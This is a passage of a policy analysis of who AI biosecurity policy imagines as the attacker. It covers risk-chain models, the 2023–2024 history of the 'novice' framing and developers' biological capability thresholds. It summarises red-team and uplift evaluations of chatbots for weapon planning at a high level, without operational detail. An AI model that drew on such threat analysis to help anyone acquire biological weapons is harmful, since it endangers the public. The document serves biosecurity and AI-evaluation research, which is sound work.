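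Montague concludes that only a well-resourced actor who intends harm could develop such a weapon, which rules out lone individuals, very small groups and accidents. States have the resources but mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war, so the remaining candidates are ideologically driven organizations of moderate size, such as Aum Shinrikyo. He would therefore put less effort into controlling access to biological tools, including screening DNA orders, and more into intelligence work to detect the large program needed to develop the weapon.

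Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who, he says, argued that graduate students and biohackers as a class "represent the bulk of the danger". But their main result was that the likely perpetrator is powerful. Montague's summary fits the case of a short chain, where weak actors overtake powerful ones, and he may have thought that progress in biotechnology had already shortened the chain. He knew their views, since he thanks both of them for criticizing drafts. Still, readers who know the model only through his paper would take it as an argument for focusing on novices, although Sandberg and Nelson's abstract could be cited just as fairly against that focus. The model supports either conclusion, depending on how many steps there are and how hard the hardest one is.

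Montague's conclusion depends heavily on his definitions. He considers only newly designed agents that spread by themselves and could cause a global catastrophe, and he classifies the leak of a natural pathogen as a matter of laboratory safety. His argument also excludes attacks with known agents, though these could still kill many people. He offers the theory because data are lacking, and his figures for the difficulty come from reasoning about environments rather than from measurement. Aum is also an awkward example, since its biological program failed long before any step of this kind.

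Sandberg and Nelson advise making the steps difficult enough and ensuring that nobody can easily bypass them. This is a better guide than the ranking, because a step that nearly everyone fails protects against every type of actor. It also draws attention to a danger that a list of separate actors hides. If a state gives a small group a finished weapon, the group skips most of the steps, and its lack of skill no longer protects anyone.

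### The chain applied to AI

In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024), Matthew Walsh of Johns Hopkins asks how much risk AI adds rather than who is most dangerous. He describes each scenario by its probability and consequences, then compares it with the same scenario in which the attacker also has AI. The difference between the two is the added risk. He divides an attack into five steps, from the first idea to delivery.

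Walsh tried this out on data from a trial in which OpenAI gave 100 people five written planning tasks. Half could use a chatbot and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Experts scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10, and Walsh used the scores as stand-ins for the chance of passing each step. He ran 10,000 simulated attempts, multiplying the five chances together each time, and assumed that a successful attempt would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

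Walsh calls the scenarios notional, and the totals have no value as forecasts. They correspond to an overall chance of success of 0.5 percent without the chatbot and 1.7 percent with it. If all five steps are equally likely to succeed, the chance of success at each step rises from about 35 to 44 percent. A small difference in written scores therefore produces a more than threefold difference in deaths, although according to Walsh, OpenAI's researchers had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. If the difference in scores was due to chance, multiplying the steps together magnified noise, but if it was real, the finding of no significance was too reassuring.

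Treating the scores as probabilities is also doubtful. A score of 10 meant that an answer contained all the key steps, but a plan with four-tenths of them does not have a 40 percent chance of working, and may have no chance at all. Walsh himself stresses that writing a plan is different from carrying it out, which is where tacit knowledge matters.

Walsh also cautions that a chain can oversimplify an attack, and that some attacks skip steps. Probability and consequences also affect each other, because a more severe disease may be harder to obtain and may provoke a stronger public health response. He found too little published evidence to estimate the effect of specialized AI tools that help engineer biology, which would matter more to strong actors. In one project, a machine-learning method did almost 29 times better than a traditional one, but the team had spent more than a year developing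 it and could have run many more rounds of ordinary experiments in that time.

Walsh kept the number of steps the same with and without AI because in June 2024 he judged that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. That judgment is now more than two years old, and it is the first thing to recheck, because weak actors overtake powerful ones in the original model when there are fewer steps.

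Later work still multiplied probabilities but asked a narrower question. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also breaks an attack into stages. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) applies this method to instructions written by a language model. It treats each step as a Bernoulli trial, an event that either succeeds or fails with a fixed probability, and multiplies the probabilities to estimate how likely a real attempt that followed the instructions would be to succeed.

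MOCET covers only non-state actors and only the "Build" phase of an attack, a critical bottleneck in its threat model. Improvement in that phase matters more than improvement elsewhere if the phase is the hardest, but if Montague is right about where the difficulty lies, a model could score much higher without bringing a global catastrophe much closer. With states left out, the scores also can't be used to compare how much novices and states gain. A company could get a first estimate of that difference by running the same calculation for a trained team in a well-equipped laboratory.

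## How bioterrorism entered AI policy in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI singled out people without scientific training in March 2023, when it released GPT-4, and President Biden did the same in an executive order that October. Walsh applied the risk chain to AI later, in June 2024. The historical version of the bias charge holds that homeland security passed its threat model on to AI policy. If so, there should be evidence of this in the documents of the period, the testers' careers, and their methods.

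### From GPT-4 to the Department of Homeland Security

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to look for dangers in GPT-4. Some of them compared the model with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy, although its answers were often vague or wrong. OpenAI concluded in the *GPT-4 System Card*, its public account of the model's risks, that the information would be most useful to "individuals and non-state actors who do not have access to formal scientific training".

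This was a judgment about who would gain most from the model. The testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use it for a weapon. OpenAI had also started from a broader question, because it used NATO's definition of proliferation, which covers "state or non-state actors". The novice therefore appears in the system card as a finding of the tests, but the choice of test favored that finding. Help finding public information saves the most time for someone who has no specialists to ask, and a state program has plenty of them.

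Casagrande took his test tubes to the White House that spring, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that he was there to explain how AI could teach users such as terrorists to make dangerous viruses. The reporter may have chosen that word. Casagrande wrote of "hostile actors" and an "adversary" when he described his work to a Senate forum in December 2023, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*.

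The MIT classroom exercise became public in June, when Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described it in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four non-scientists had spent an hour asking chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified viruses that could cause a pandemic, chatbots would make them widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

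The exercise could not support such a strong claim. It had no comparison group that used only the internet, and it involved no laboratory work. Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert in causing a pandemic. The participants were also unusual novices, since they had already heard experts talk about biological risk in a course called Safeguarding the Future. Even so, the journal Science ran a news story about the exercise, and many others followed. Lentzos and colleagues credit this coverage with helping bring the subject to the attention of top policymakers. Before an AI safety summit that autumn, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

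The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October, defined a class of powerful AI models that could seriously threaten security or public health, and gave three examples of how they might do so. The first was by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other two were powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control, for which the order did not specify the user's level of skill. Because these were only examples, a model that helped only experts could still have met the definition. Paul Scharre of CNAS called all three risks "somewhat speculative" in its annotated copy of the order (2023).

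Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They expressed particular concern about biotechnology and cybersecurity but named no attacker. China and the United States both took part, so a passage about state weapons programs would have been hard to agree on. The declaration mentions "deliberate or unintentional" harm, but "unintentional" seems to refer mainly to AI systems escaping human control, so the phrase is weak evidence of concern about laboratory accidents.

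The executive order had also asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess how AI might increase the danger from weapons of mass destruction, and the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies, according to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*. DHS sent its report to the White House in April 2024 and published it in June, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes DHS warning of "novel risks to the homeland" because AI could help "malign actors" plan and carry out attacks. Mary Ellen Callahan, who headed the office responsible for the report, said in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would lower barriers "for all actors". The department also noted that gaps in regulation, combined with AI tools, could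 make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not.

The DHS report discusses states and insiders mainly in connection with theft. According to MeriTalk, the department wanted developers to protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from "both non-state and state actors", and suggested that they invest in insider threat programs. These measures address a government that steals a model, but not one that uses an ordinary subscription to speed up its own weapons research.

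| Event | Attacker named | States | Insiders | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 tests, March 2023 | Individuals and non-state actors without formal training | In a footnote's definition | No | No |
| MIT exercise, June 2023 | Untrained people who intend harm | No | No | Only as something the public believes possible |
| Executive order, October 2023 (definition only) | Non-experts | No | No | No |
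| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | None | No | No | Unintentional harm in general |
| Casagrande's Senate statement, December 2023 | Hostile actors, from novices to experienced scientists | No | Scientists, without reference to their access | No |
| DHS report, April 2024 | Malign actors | As possible thieves of models | As a risk to model security | As unintended research outcomes |

The table weakens the claim of inheritance from homeland security. An AI company was the first in this sequence to single out untrained people, while the Department of Homeland Security, set up in response to the 2001 attacks, came last and wrote the broadest account. Officials could still have influenced the earlier documents in private. Casagrande's briefing shows that they were discussing the subject by spring 2023, but the public documents don't show what they did with the information.

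### People, citations and methods

Casagrande is the clearest case of someone who moved from biodefense into AI testing. He ran Gryphon Scientific, a small biosecurity consultancy whose staff on the project had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. By his account, Anthropic approached Gryphon first, and the firm had been working with AI developers since February 2023. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) compared four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Gryphon had helped with three of them, for RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, while the fourth, an MIT exercise, had no outside help. Because Gryphon advised on most of these early tests, its assumptions could spread quickly even if nobody else shared them.

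But Casagrande's background does not point clearly toward lone terrorists. UN weapons inspectors investigate governments, so if people simply carried their old threat models into new jobs, he would have warned about states. His Senate statement doesn't mention any government weapons program. He found that the models could help experienced scientists as well as novices, the scientists with parts of weapons work that lie outside scientific training and the novices with other parts. Gryphon also held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to look for other kinds of misuse, including disruption of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. He said this was meant to keep people from viewing AI safety "with a narrow lens", which is close to what Hersman and Nelson asked for in their article, which opens with his story.

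The people who tested GPT-4 for weapons risks also had backgrounds in arms control and conflict between states. According to Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations studies how AI could affect the risk of unintended conflict between countries, and other testers specialized in chemical weapons or in verifying nuclear warheads. Kahn spent about ten hours on the model and "didn't think it was that scary". John Burden of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Gaulkin that the biggest risk at the time was a bad actor, "possibly a state", using more specialized AI to find harmful compounds.

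Citations give somewhat better support to the claim that AI policy inherited its concern about bioterrorism from homeland security. Peppin and colleagues trace the worry about chatbots to the information access threat model, an older idea in biosecurity research that more knowledge makes an attacker more capable. The work they cite for it dates from 2021, which shows that the idea is older than ChatGPT but not that it began with homeland security.

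*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) makes a more direct link. Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, drew on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book and Danzig's study of Aum Shinrikyo to ask whether a chatbot could have supplied knowledge that past programs, such as those of Aum, al-Qaeda and Iraq, lacked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book explains why biological weapons are hard to make, and Sandbrink used it as a list of obstacles that AI might remove. He accepted that muscle memory, such as the feel for handling a pipette, might remain out of reach, but thought an AI assistant could pass on undocumented adjustments to a procedure and combine knowledge from several specialties. He also argued that more people might try to make biological weapons if they believed it had become easier.

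In 2023, Sandbrink drew on the history of bioterrorism, but he considered more than lone amateurs. He thought chatbots would mainly help people with less training, while biological design tools would help sophisticated groups and states. These tools are AI systems trained on biological data that help scientists design proteins and other agents. He thought they might also make biological weapons more attractive to governments by making the weapons' effects more predictable. He mentioned accidental release as well, and called all of these dangers largely speculative.

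The testing methods also have mixed origins. Red teaming, in which testers take an attacker's point of view, comes from security work. Casagrande's team wrote several dozen questions covering the whole route to a weapon, and asked each one at least ten times because a chatbot's answers vary. An inspector deciding whether a government has a complete weapons program needs a similar list. Companies may therefore have adopted a method suited to studying states and applied it to individuals. The later trials for RAND and OpenAI added a comparison group that had only the internet, a standard feature of experimental design that did not come from counterterrorism.

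Gryphon's tests also offer a simple explanation for why the alarm began in 2023, which is that the models had become much better. The team asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of the models that imitated the performance of earlier ones, and these versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought he would probably have judged the risk to be low if he had done the study a year earlier. Such an improvement was enough to worry officials even without a fixation on terrorists, but it does not by itself explain why they thought first of novices.

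### Existential risk and the ordinary customer

Writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, had their own reasons to worry about individuals, including Toby Ord's point that the pool of potential attackers is growing. If the focus on novices came from these writers, we would expect the documents to emphasize pandemics over local attacks, estimate how many people could start a pandemic, and discuss future models.

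Kevin Esvelt, the MIT paper's senior figure, conceived the exercise, and the paper cites his 2022 article subtitled "Preparing for a future in which thousands can release new pandemics". Soice and colleagues warned that chatbots could greatly increase the number of individuals able to kill tens of millions. They thought the viruses in the exercise that a non-scientist might obtain were unlikely to cause a pandemic, even if someone released one on purpose, but they expected scientists to discover more dangerous agents.

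However, Esvelt's earlier warning was about people with training. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, he told Congress in 2022 that biology resembled a world in which thousands of engineers could assemble a nuclear device but nobody knew which design would work. Peppin and colleagues cite him among the sources for an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. The existential-risk argument was already about individuals, and chatbots gave its supporters a reason to extend it to people with no training.

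Open Philanthropy funded work in both this tradition and biodefense. It supported Sandbrink's doctoral research and had paid for the Clade X exercise, so the two possible origins are hard to separate. Still, the two origins imply different attackers. After 2001, officials mostly worried about organized terrorists backed by a government, who do not appear in the GPT-4 tests, the MIT exercise or the executive order's definition.

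The other possible origin is commercial. Most chatbot users are individuals, so a company considering how its product might cause harm will naturally start with a single user. It will want to know what the product offers that user beyond a search engine, and it can leave open whether the user is a terrorist, because it usually can't tell.

The GPT-4 system card fits this explanation well. OpenAI listed weapons among twelve areas of risk, alongside privacy and made-up facts. It wrote of "proliferators" and "threat actors", and measured how much time the model saved compared with search engines. It chose what to test partly by where user interest was growing. It also admitted that its way of finding experts probably favored risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The bias it described came from universities and the AI industry rather than from homeland security.

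But a company's customers also include scientists, and OpenAI's next study did not focus only on novices. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, the company recruited biology experts as well as students, 50 of each by Peppin and colleagues' count. The commercial explanation also can't account for the executive order by itself, since the White House had no product to sell. The order's drafters may have taken the idea of the novice from OpenAI's conclusion or from the MIT exercise, both already public, but the order does not say where the phrase came from.

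Each origin seems to explain a different part of the threat model. Arms control supplied much of the vocabulary and several of the testers, while existential-risk research contributed the focus on pandemics and the worry about individuals. Because chatbots answer questions, the obvious test was whether they could make up for a user's lack of training. Homeland security had already created an audience for these concerns, but any other contribution is harder to find.

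This history also makes the focus on novices look less like an unexamined error. OpenAI concluded that novices benefited most from one model in early 2023, for the same reason that supports focusing on added risk. The weak point was that a presidential order later turned this finding into a general definition, because biological design tools were already available and, by Sandbrink's reasoning, would mainly benefit people other than novices.

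### After 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reference to non-experts, in January 2025. In July his administration published America's AI Action Plan, which warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules". Unlike the 2023 definition, the phrase "malicious actors" does not specify the attacker's level of skill. It could cover a student, a terrorist organization, a disgruntled scientist or a foreign government.

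The plan's main biological measure calls for stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order and a way for them to share data. Screening works best against people who have to buy from a supplier and have no good reason to place the order. A scientist at a respected laboratory may have a plausible reason, and a state program can make its own DNA. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that a screening requirement tied to federal research funding began under Biden's order, and that a later order kept it in place after Biden's was revoked. The plan also asks government agencies to evaluate AI models for biological and other national security risks. These evaluations could cover help to skilled users if the evaluators choose to test for it. Policy on accidents developed mostly through a separate order on biological research.

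CSIS, a Washington think tank, interpreted the plan as a response to bioterrorism. To argue for urgency, it noted that the American program of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people and the Japanese one about 3,000, while Aum had fewer than two dozen technical members. It argued that AI could further reduce the number of experts needed. But Aum's biological program failed, so the comparison is not evidence that two dozen people could do what had once taken thousands. CSIS also quoted a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which warned that AI could make biological weapons accessible to "individuals with malevolent intent". Individuals therefore remained prominent in the debate around the plan, although the plan had used a broader term.

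Britain's emphasis is also mixed. Hersman and Nelson note that its 2025 Strategic Defence Review prioritized chemical and biological defense, which can protect against states as well as terrorists. The head of MI5, though, has warned that AI might help unsophisticated attackers.

Since the Action Plan, US policy has moved toward monitoring. Under a July 2026 policy on high-risk research, the White House science office will bring agencies together to follow developments involving both AI and biology, and scientists can continue to use AI in federally funded work, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy gives officials wide discretion over which dangers to look for, but the White House has had fewer specialists to make those judgments. It had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of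 Biden's term, former officials told the Washington Post in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cuts early in Trump's second term depleted that expertise, and by August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defenses again.

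## Whom company safety thresholds are written against

AI developers set their own capability thresholds, the levels of biological ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. Most developers define a threshold by the person or group the model could help. The lowest thresholds usually concern people with modest training, as critics complain, but several companies also have a higher one for experts or well-funded teams.

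### How the policies describe the attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers as of 21 April 2026. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from that survey. The others come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and a report by Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization.

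| Threshold | Version | Words for the attacker | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Novices with some science |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | "a well-resourced team" | A well-resourced group |
| OpenAI, High | 2, 15 April 2025 | "'novice' actors" | Novices with some science |
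| OpenAI, Critical | 2, 15 April 2025 | "an expert" | A trained person, or nobody if the model works alone |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, 22 September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Anyone without a large budget, at any level of skill |
| Meta | 2.0, 8 April 2026 | From "low and moderate skill actors" to "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | Novices, trained people and well-resourced groups |
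| xAI | 31 December 2025 | None | Unspecified |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | 1.0, 2025 | "threat actors" | Depends on the scenario |

Five of the twelve developers in Zhang's survey (Anthropic, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) describe an expert or a well-resourced group in their passages on weapons of mass destruction. Amazon, G42 and Google DeepMind mention only people with less skill or money, and the remaining four describe nobody. The claim that companies consider only novices is wrong about some of the most important developers. The complaint that companies overlook states is better supported, because none of the twelve names a government as the attacker in these passages. Google DeepMind mentions "well-resourced state actors", but in connection with cyberattacks.

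The companies also assume that a novice has some technical background. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which would include a physics graduate who has never grown bacteria. The non-scientists in the MIT classroom exercise would not have met either definition.

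The Chinese framework sets "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Each yellow line is a scenario that combines a setting, a source of the threat and a capability, so the source could be a student in one scenario and a government in another. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) applied the framework to 18 models. It could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and said it would need detailed threat modeling to say more. Its tests measured the models' knowledge and their ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and such scores do not show which kind of attacker would benefit.

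### Anthropic's two levels

A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic then applies its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on conversations, controlled access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it stopped promising to meet its most ambitious safety standards regardless of what its competitors did, but it kept the ASL-3 commitment unconditional, as GovAI noted in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

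CB-2 concerns skilled attackers. Anthropic assumes that the main barrier to making a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 is a shortage of world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from top universities. A model reaches CB-2 if it would let that team make such a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of those specialists.

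Such a team looks more like Aum Shinrikyo with better scientists than like the Soviet program. The definition also fits some governments better than others, since a poorer government might gain a great deal from a substitute for leading specialists, while a superpower that already employs them would gain little.

If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. It would not have to stop developing the model. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry secure models against well-resourced thieves, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

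An earlier version of this threshold, which Anthropic added in March 2025, covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 the phrase was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and on 26 May Anthropic introduced the current test of whether a model can replace scarce specialists. It said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic presented the change as a clarification.

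Anthropic's policy now discusses states and insiders mainly in the part about AI that automates research. It recommends that, once models can do the work of large research teams, developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that the same is true of malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive. The fields listed in this part include weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only whether models can automate AI research.

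Which attackers a company plans for also affects how well it guards its models. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that these people were more likely to get access through a flaw in the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. This is the same argument from numbers, and it does not account for the possibility that a single thief could publish a stolen model and supply all those users at once.

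Google DeepMind similarly expects low- to medium-resourced actors to gain most from AI help with weapons, and considers them "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of cybercrime syndicates and insiders. If it expected a state program to gain most, the same reasoning would require security against state hackers.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered, in making known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI associates this level with the danger of more frequent "terror events by non-state actors". It requires safeguards before such a model is released and stronger security during development.

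A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the work without any human help. OpenAI's written commitment at this level is much stronger than Anthropic's at CB-2, because OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's handling of cyberattack risk suggests that such a halt need not last long. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for that risk, and it prepared to release the model with stronger safeguards.

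OpenAI has made the argument from added risk one of its rules. It tracks a danger most closely only if existing tools could not already produce the same outcome at the same scale, for the same cost, or for the same attacker. The danger from a government that could already make a known weapon does not meet this test unless AI makes the weapon much cheaper or more destructive. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, because biological weapons could do more harm. This practice supports Hersman and Nelson's complaint that companies neglect chemical attacks.

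Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for an expert who wants a known weapon. Bruce Ivins, as the FBI described him, was far too skilled to count as a novice, and the anthrax in the letters was not new. A state program that wanted to produce an old agent in large quantities would fall into the same gap. The Soviet staff at Stepnogorsk needed five years for such a task, so an AI assistant would have plenty of work to speed up.

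The companies can fairly reply that once a model reaches the first level, its safeguards apply to experts as well as novices unless the company grants an exemption. Experts also need less help with weapons they already understand. But they are better at recognizing good advice, and a test designed around novices won't measure how much they gain. This gap in testing matters in practice because the users Anthropic blocked in the cases CBS News reported were scientists.

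### How the companies classed recent models

Anthropic and OpenAI have placed their strongest recent models at the first biological level and none at the second. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its second level.

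The two statements are consistent, because a model can help a team of experts a great deal without substituting for a specialist they lack. But Anthropic had introduced the replacement test only two weeks earlier. The April wording covered assistance to expert-backed teams, so under it the same finding might have put the model over the threshold, depending on how far the help extended to novel weapons.

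Anthropic had also struggled with the older wording about states. According to Zhang, when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programs. Anthropic warned that ruling this out "may soon be difficult or impossible".

Anthropic may have changed the test because its models were about to fail it, or because the old test was too loose, since almost any good research tool helps a funded team of experts to some extent. The timing fits both explanations. Either way, after the change Anthropic could report substantial help to skilled attackers without triggering the level it had created for those attackers.

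Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, gives clearer reasons for keeping later models below CB-2. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. The company found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1, and several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 had not improved. It still gave Opus 5.5 the "expanded biological safeguards" it had used for Fable 5. Anthropic's policy calls for a similar expansion at CB-2, so the company seems to have adopted part of the response before declaring that a model had reached the threshold.

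Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same model with stronger safeguards, and organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model it released on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model uses the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, and OpenAI classed it as High in biology and chemistry, below Critical. Only approved organizations can use it, and government bodies can apply separately for biodefense work. Most of the people who could misuse it are therefore trained staff with legitimate access, although the High level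 is about what novices could do.

These classifications may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework after Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels when it released GPT-Rosalind-6.

### What companies can measure

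Companies have a practical reason to start with novices. They can recruit volunteers, give half of them a chatbot, and compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment on state programs. Only a handful exist, they work in secret for years, and a government that offered its program for study would be admitting to a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. To estimate what AI adds, a company would also have to know what the program could already do, and governments classify that information.

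OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for dangers whose potential for severe harm can be closely followed with tests. It places nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower category for further research, and would decide on safeguards for them in consultation with the US government, given the difficulty of handling classified information. A state biological program presents much the same difficulty with classified information.

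But companies don't always use the advantage that novices offer. One of OpenAI's four tests of GPT-Rosalind-6 was a set of questions on biological risk, written with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that Casagrande ran. According to Infobae, the model scored 78.3 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide, the score was 85 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI defines High by what a novice could do, but this test involves no novices. It measures the model's knowledge, which would also be useful to a scientist.

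Companies can also test skilled users. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2. One of the two scenarios involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

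The exercise weakens the claim that companies can measure only how much AI helps novices, but it provides little evidence about states. A state program has years to work, production facilities and experienced teams, and two days with a chatbot cannot measure what AI would add to those. Some of the evidence is also opinion, because participants were guessing what they could have done without the model.

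Thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. He was not convinced that this method would catch when a model did become dangerous. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A government could test help to states more thoroughly than a company could, because it has scientists with security clearances, secure laboratories and intelligence about foreign programs. Hersman and Nelson want cooperation close to this. Companies have good reason to begin with novices because help to states is hard to test, but that difficulty is not evidence that states would gain less.

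### Outside reviews

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic outside review, though it predates the latest versions of several policies. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

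Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not yet identified, and worked from fixed categories such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. A company that never searches outside its categories could easily miss an accident pathway or a new kind of insider. Every company also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a high score would not prove that a company had chosen the right attacker or kept its promises.

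OpenAI's High level is vaguely worded. ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is unclear whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices to make a weapon or all of them. If a million people had the required background, the threshold could mean 100 potential attackers or a million.

How a company's framework describes the attacker may soon matter in court. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Regulators can hold a company to more if its framework describes the attacker precisely than if it doesn't describe one at all.

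Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register the plan for a trial. The description would cover six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A simple label like "expert" would fit both Ivins and Aum's program head, but their descriptions under Zhang's scheme would be very different, because Ivins allegedly worked alone, while the program head had the cult's money and helpers.

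These details can change a test result. Suppose that a model gives a correct answer to a hard question on 2 percent of attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 percent

while in 100 attempts it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

A tester who imagines a hurried amateur might allow five attempts, while one who imagines a patient organization might allow 100. Allowing 100 also means assuming that the attacker can recognize the correct answer, which an expert is more likely to be able to do. The same model could therefore look safe or dangerous depending on which attacker the tester imagines.

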